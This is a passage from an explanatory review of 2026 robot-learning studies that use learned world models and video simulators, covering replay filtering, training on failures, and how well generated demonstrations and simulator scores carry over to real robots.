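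In the audit, prediction accuracy and policy success diverged, but this does not show that a learned simulator inherited an error from a physics engine. Singh did not compare the engine behind the recordings with a real robot, or look for a wrong prediction that matched one of that engine's known faults. If a mismatch between the two engines had been the main problem, fine-tuning on MuJoCo data should have helped. Instead, it usually stopped the policies from walking, though fine-tuning may also have damaged something else in the network.

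The study also covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, and it uses body measurements instead of video. Singh did the work alone, with AI assistance, and nobody else has reproduced it. None of the policies were tested on hardware, and training on a laptop limited most of them to 500 updates, so even the best of them fell often.

### Videos that show success when a replay fails

A video model makes a similar mistake about failure in *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to train a robot arm without human demonstrations. The researchers rebuilt real scenes in a simulator, where scripts performed tasks such as closing a drawer or slicing a sausage. They then fine-tuned NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on 100 to 150 of these simulated trajectories per task, after masking out everything except the arm and the objects it touched.

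The fine-tuned model starts from a realistic picture and generates a video of the robot doing the task. A second network infers the commands that would produce the arm movements in the video. Jiang and colleagues then replay those commands in the simulator. In one example, the gripper is in the wrong place and the replay fails, although the generated video shows the task succeeding.

One possible cause of this result is that scripted demonstrations usually succeed, so the model may have learned to expect success. The model may also misjudge depth, since a gripper in front of an object can appear to touch it in a flat image. The network that infers the commands could also be at fault. A wrong law of motion inherited from the simulator cannot easily explain the result, because the simulator's own physics produced the failure.

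Replaying the commands let the researchers discard trajectories that failed. To test whether this helped, they trained policies on different data mixtures and ran them on a real robot, with 20 trials for each of seven tasks.

| Share of training trajectories that passed the replay | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 24% |

The columns give average success rates for two common kinds of robot policy. Trained only on real demonstrations, the policies averaged 54% and 64%, compared with 4% and 9% when trained only on raw simulated data. The simulator was therefore useful for checking whether a movement would work, but its images were poor training data.

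The replay cannot reveal an error that is also in the simulator, such as letting a part slide into a hole where a real part would jam.

### Training on actions that fail

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) measured how often robot world models falsely predict success. One model, Cosmos Policy, scores each action sequence from 0 to 1 for expected success. On a set of LIBERO tasks, failed sequences averaged 0.601 and successful ones averaged 0.603, so the model barely distinguished them.

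To correct this, the researchers took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a certain point on, such as by making the gripper let go too soon. They ran each altered version to see whether it failed, then fine-tuned the model on the results. Afterwards, the average value was 0.300 for failing actions and 0.582 for successful ones.

These altered demonstrations worked much better than a policy's own failed attempts. With 140 failures of either kind, the difference in value between successful and failing actions was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. The two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failures, but the result is still evidence for the value of replay in simulation.

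Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a video model and a real robot arm, using failures they recorded on the arm. A model trained only on successes generated an ending closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failing action sequences. After training on failures, it did so for 10 of 30.

Better predictions did not lead to better control here either. On the LIBERO tasks, the robot's average success rate was 96.6% after training on failures and 96.8% after the same amount of training without them. The model also became somewhat more likely to label successful actions on the original tasks as failures.

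Other developers have tried related methods. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains its world model on simulated failures from the start. *StressDream* (2026) steers generated videos toward plausible failures, because ordinary generation often misses them. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) starts from a video model trained on simulated footage and keeps updating it with the improved policy's attempts, so the model's training data includes the new situations the policy encounters.

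### Generated demonstrations that work on real robots

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, report much better results from a learned simulator. For each of six real tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block and threading a rope through clips, they recorded about 600 episodes of a person operating a two-armed robot in an exploratory way, which took around six hours per task. They trained a small video model on the recordings, with the robot's actions as an input.

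A person could then control the robot inside the model and record demonstrations without using a real robot. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 100 of these demonstrations per task and compared those policies with ones trained on 100 real demonstrations.

| Policy type | Average score with generated demonstrations | Average score with real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
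| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The results are close for the first two types of policy. The difference of almost 16 points for π0.5 is harder to dismiss, although each real-world result is based on only 10 trials per task.

They also tested policies from different stages of training, both inside the model and on the real robot. The correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.85 and 0.99 on four tasks. Including half-trained policies widens the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. On three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the model than on the robot.

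### Why the results differ

The projects gave their models different data and used them in different ways.

| | ANYmal audit | Grounded-Dreamer | Interactive World Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simulated motion; the released recording has no falls | 100 to 150 simulated trajectories per task, added to a general video model | About 600 real exploratory episodes per task |
| Source of actions | A policy searching for reward | Commands inferred from a finished video | A person controlling the robot inside the model |
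| Overlap with training data | Only 13% of speed commands were close to a recorded one | New scenes composed partly from photographs | Test scenes drawn from the training range |

Exploratory recordings contain missed grasps and clumsy pushes as well as successes, so the Interactive World Simulator's model had a chance to learn what happens when an action goes wrong. The model also received actions as input for every prediction. In Grounded-Dreamer, the video comes before the commands, so nothing during generation forces the outcome to match a particular gripper movement.

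It probably also matters that a person recorded the demonstrations. Someone trying to put a mug on a plate moves in familiar ways and has no reason to look for movements that the model rewards by mistake, and the policies copied those demonstrations. In the audit, training searched for reward directly and reached states that were absent from the network's training data. The Interactive World Simulator might show the same weakness if a policy were trained in it by trial and error.

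The tasks were also easier to predict. Wang and colleagues restricted some of the robot's movements, for instance by keeping the arms in one plane while they pushed the block. A walking robot, by contrast, has to keep its balance throughout, and one bad step can end the episode. Because all these conditions changed together, the results do not show which one mattered most.

The Interactive World Simulator could support a direct test of inherited errors, because Wang and colleagues built the block-pushing task both on a real table and in MuJoCo. They trained the MuJoCo version of their model on 10,000 simulated episodes, and policies trained on its output did about as well as policies trained on MuJoCo's own data. But those policies were also tested in MuJoCo, so they would have done just as well if the model had copied MuJoCo's friction errors.

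Researchers could instead run both sets of policies on the real table, along with a third set trained in the model that learned from real recordings. The cameras, scenes and demonstrations would have to match as closely as possible. If the policies trained in MuJoCo and in its learned copy both left the block off target in the same direction, and the third set did not, the engine's error would have reached the robot through the learned simulator.
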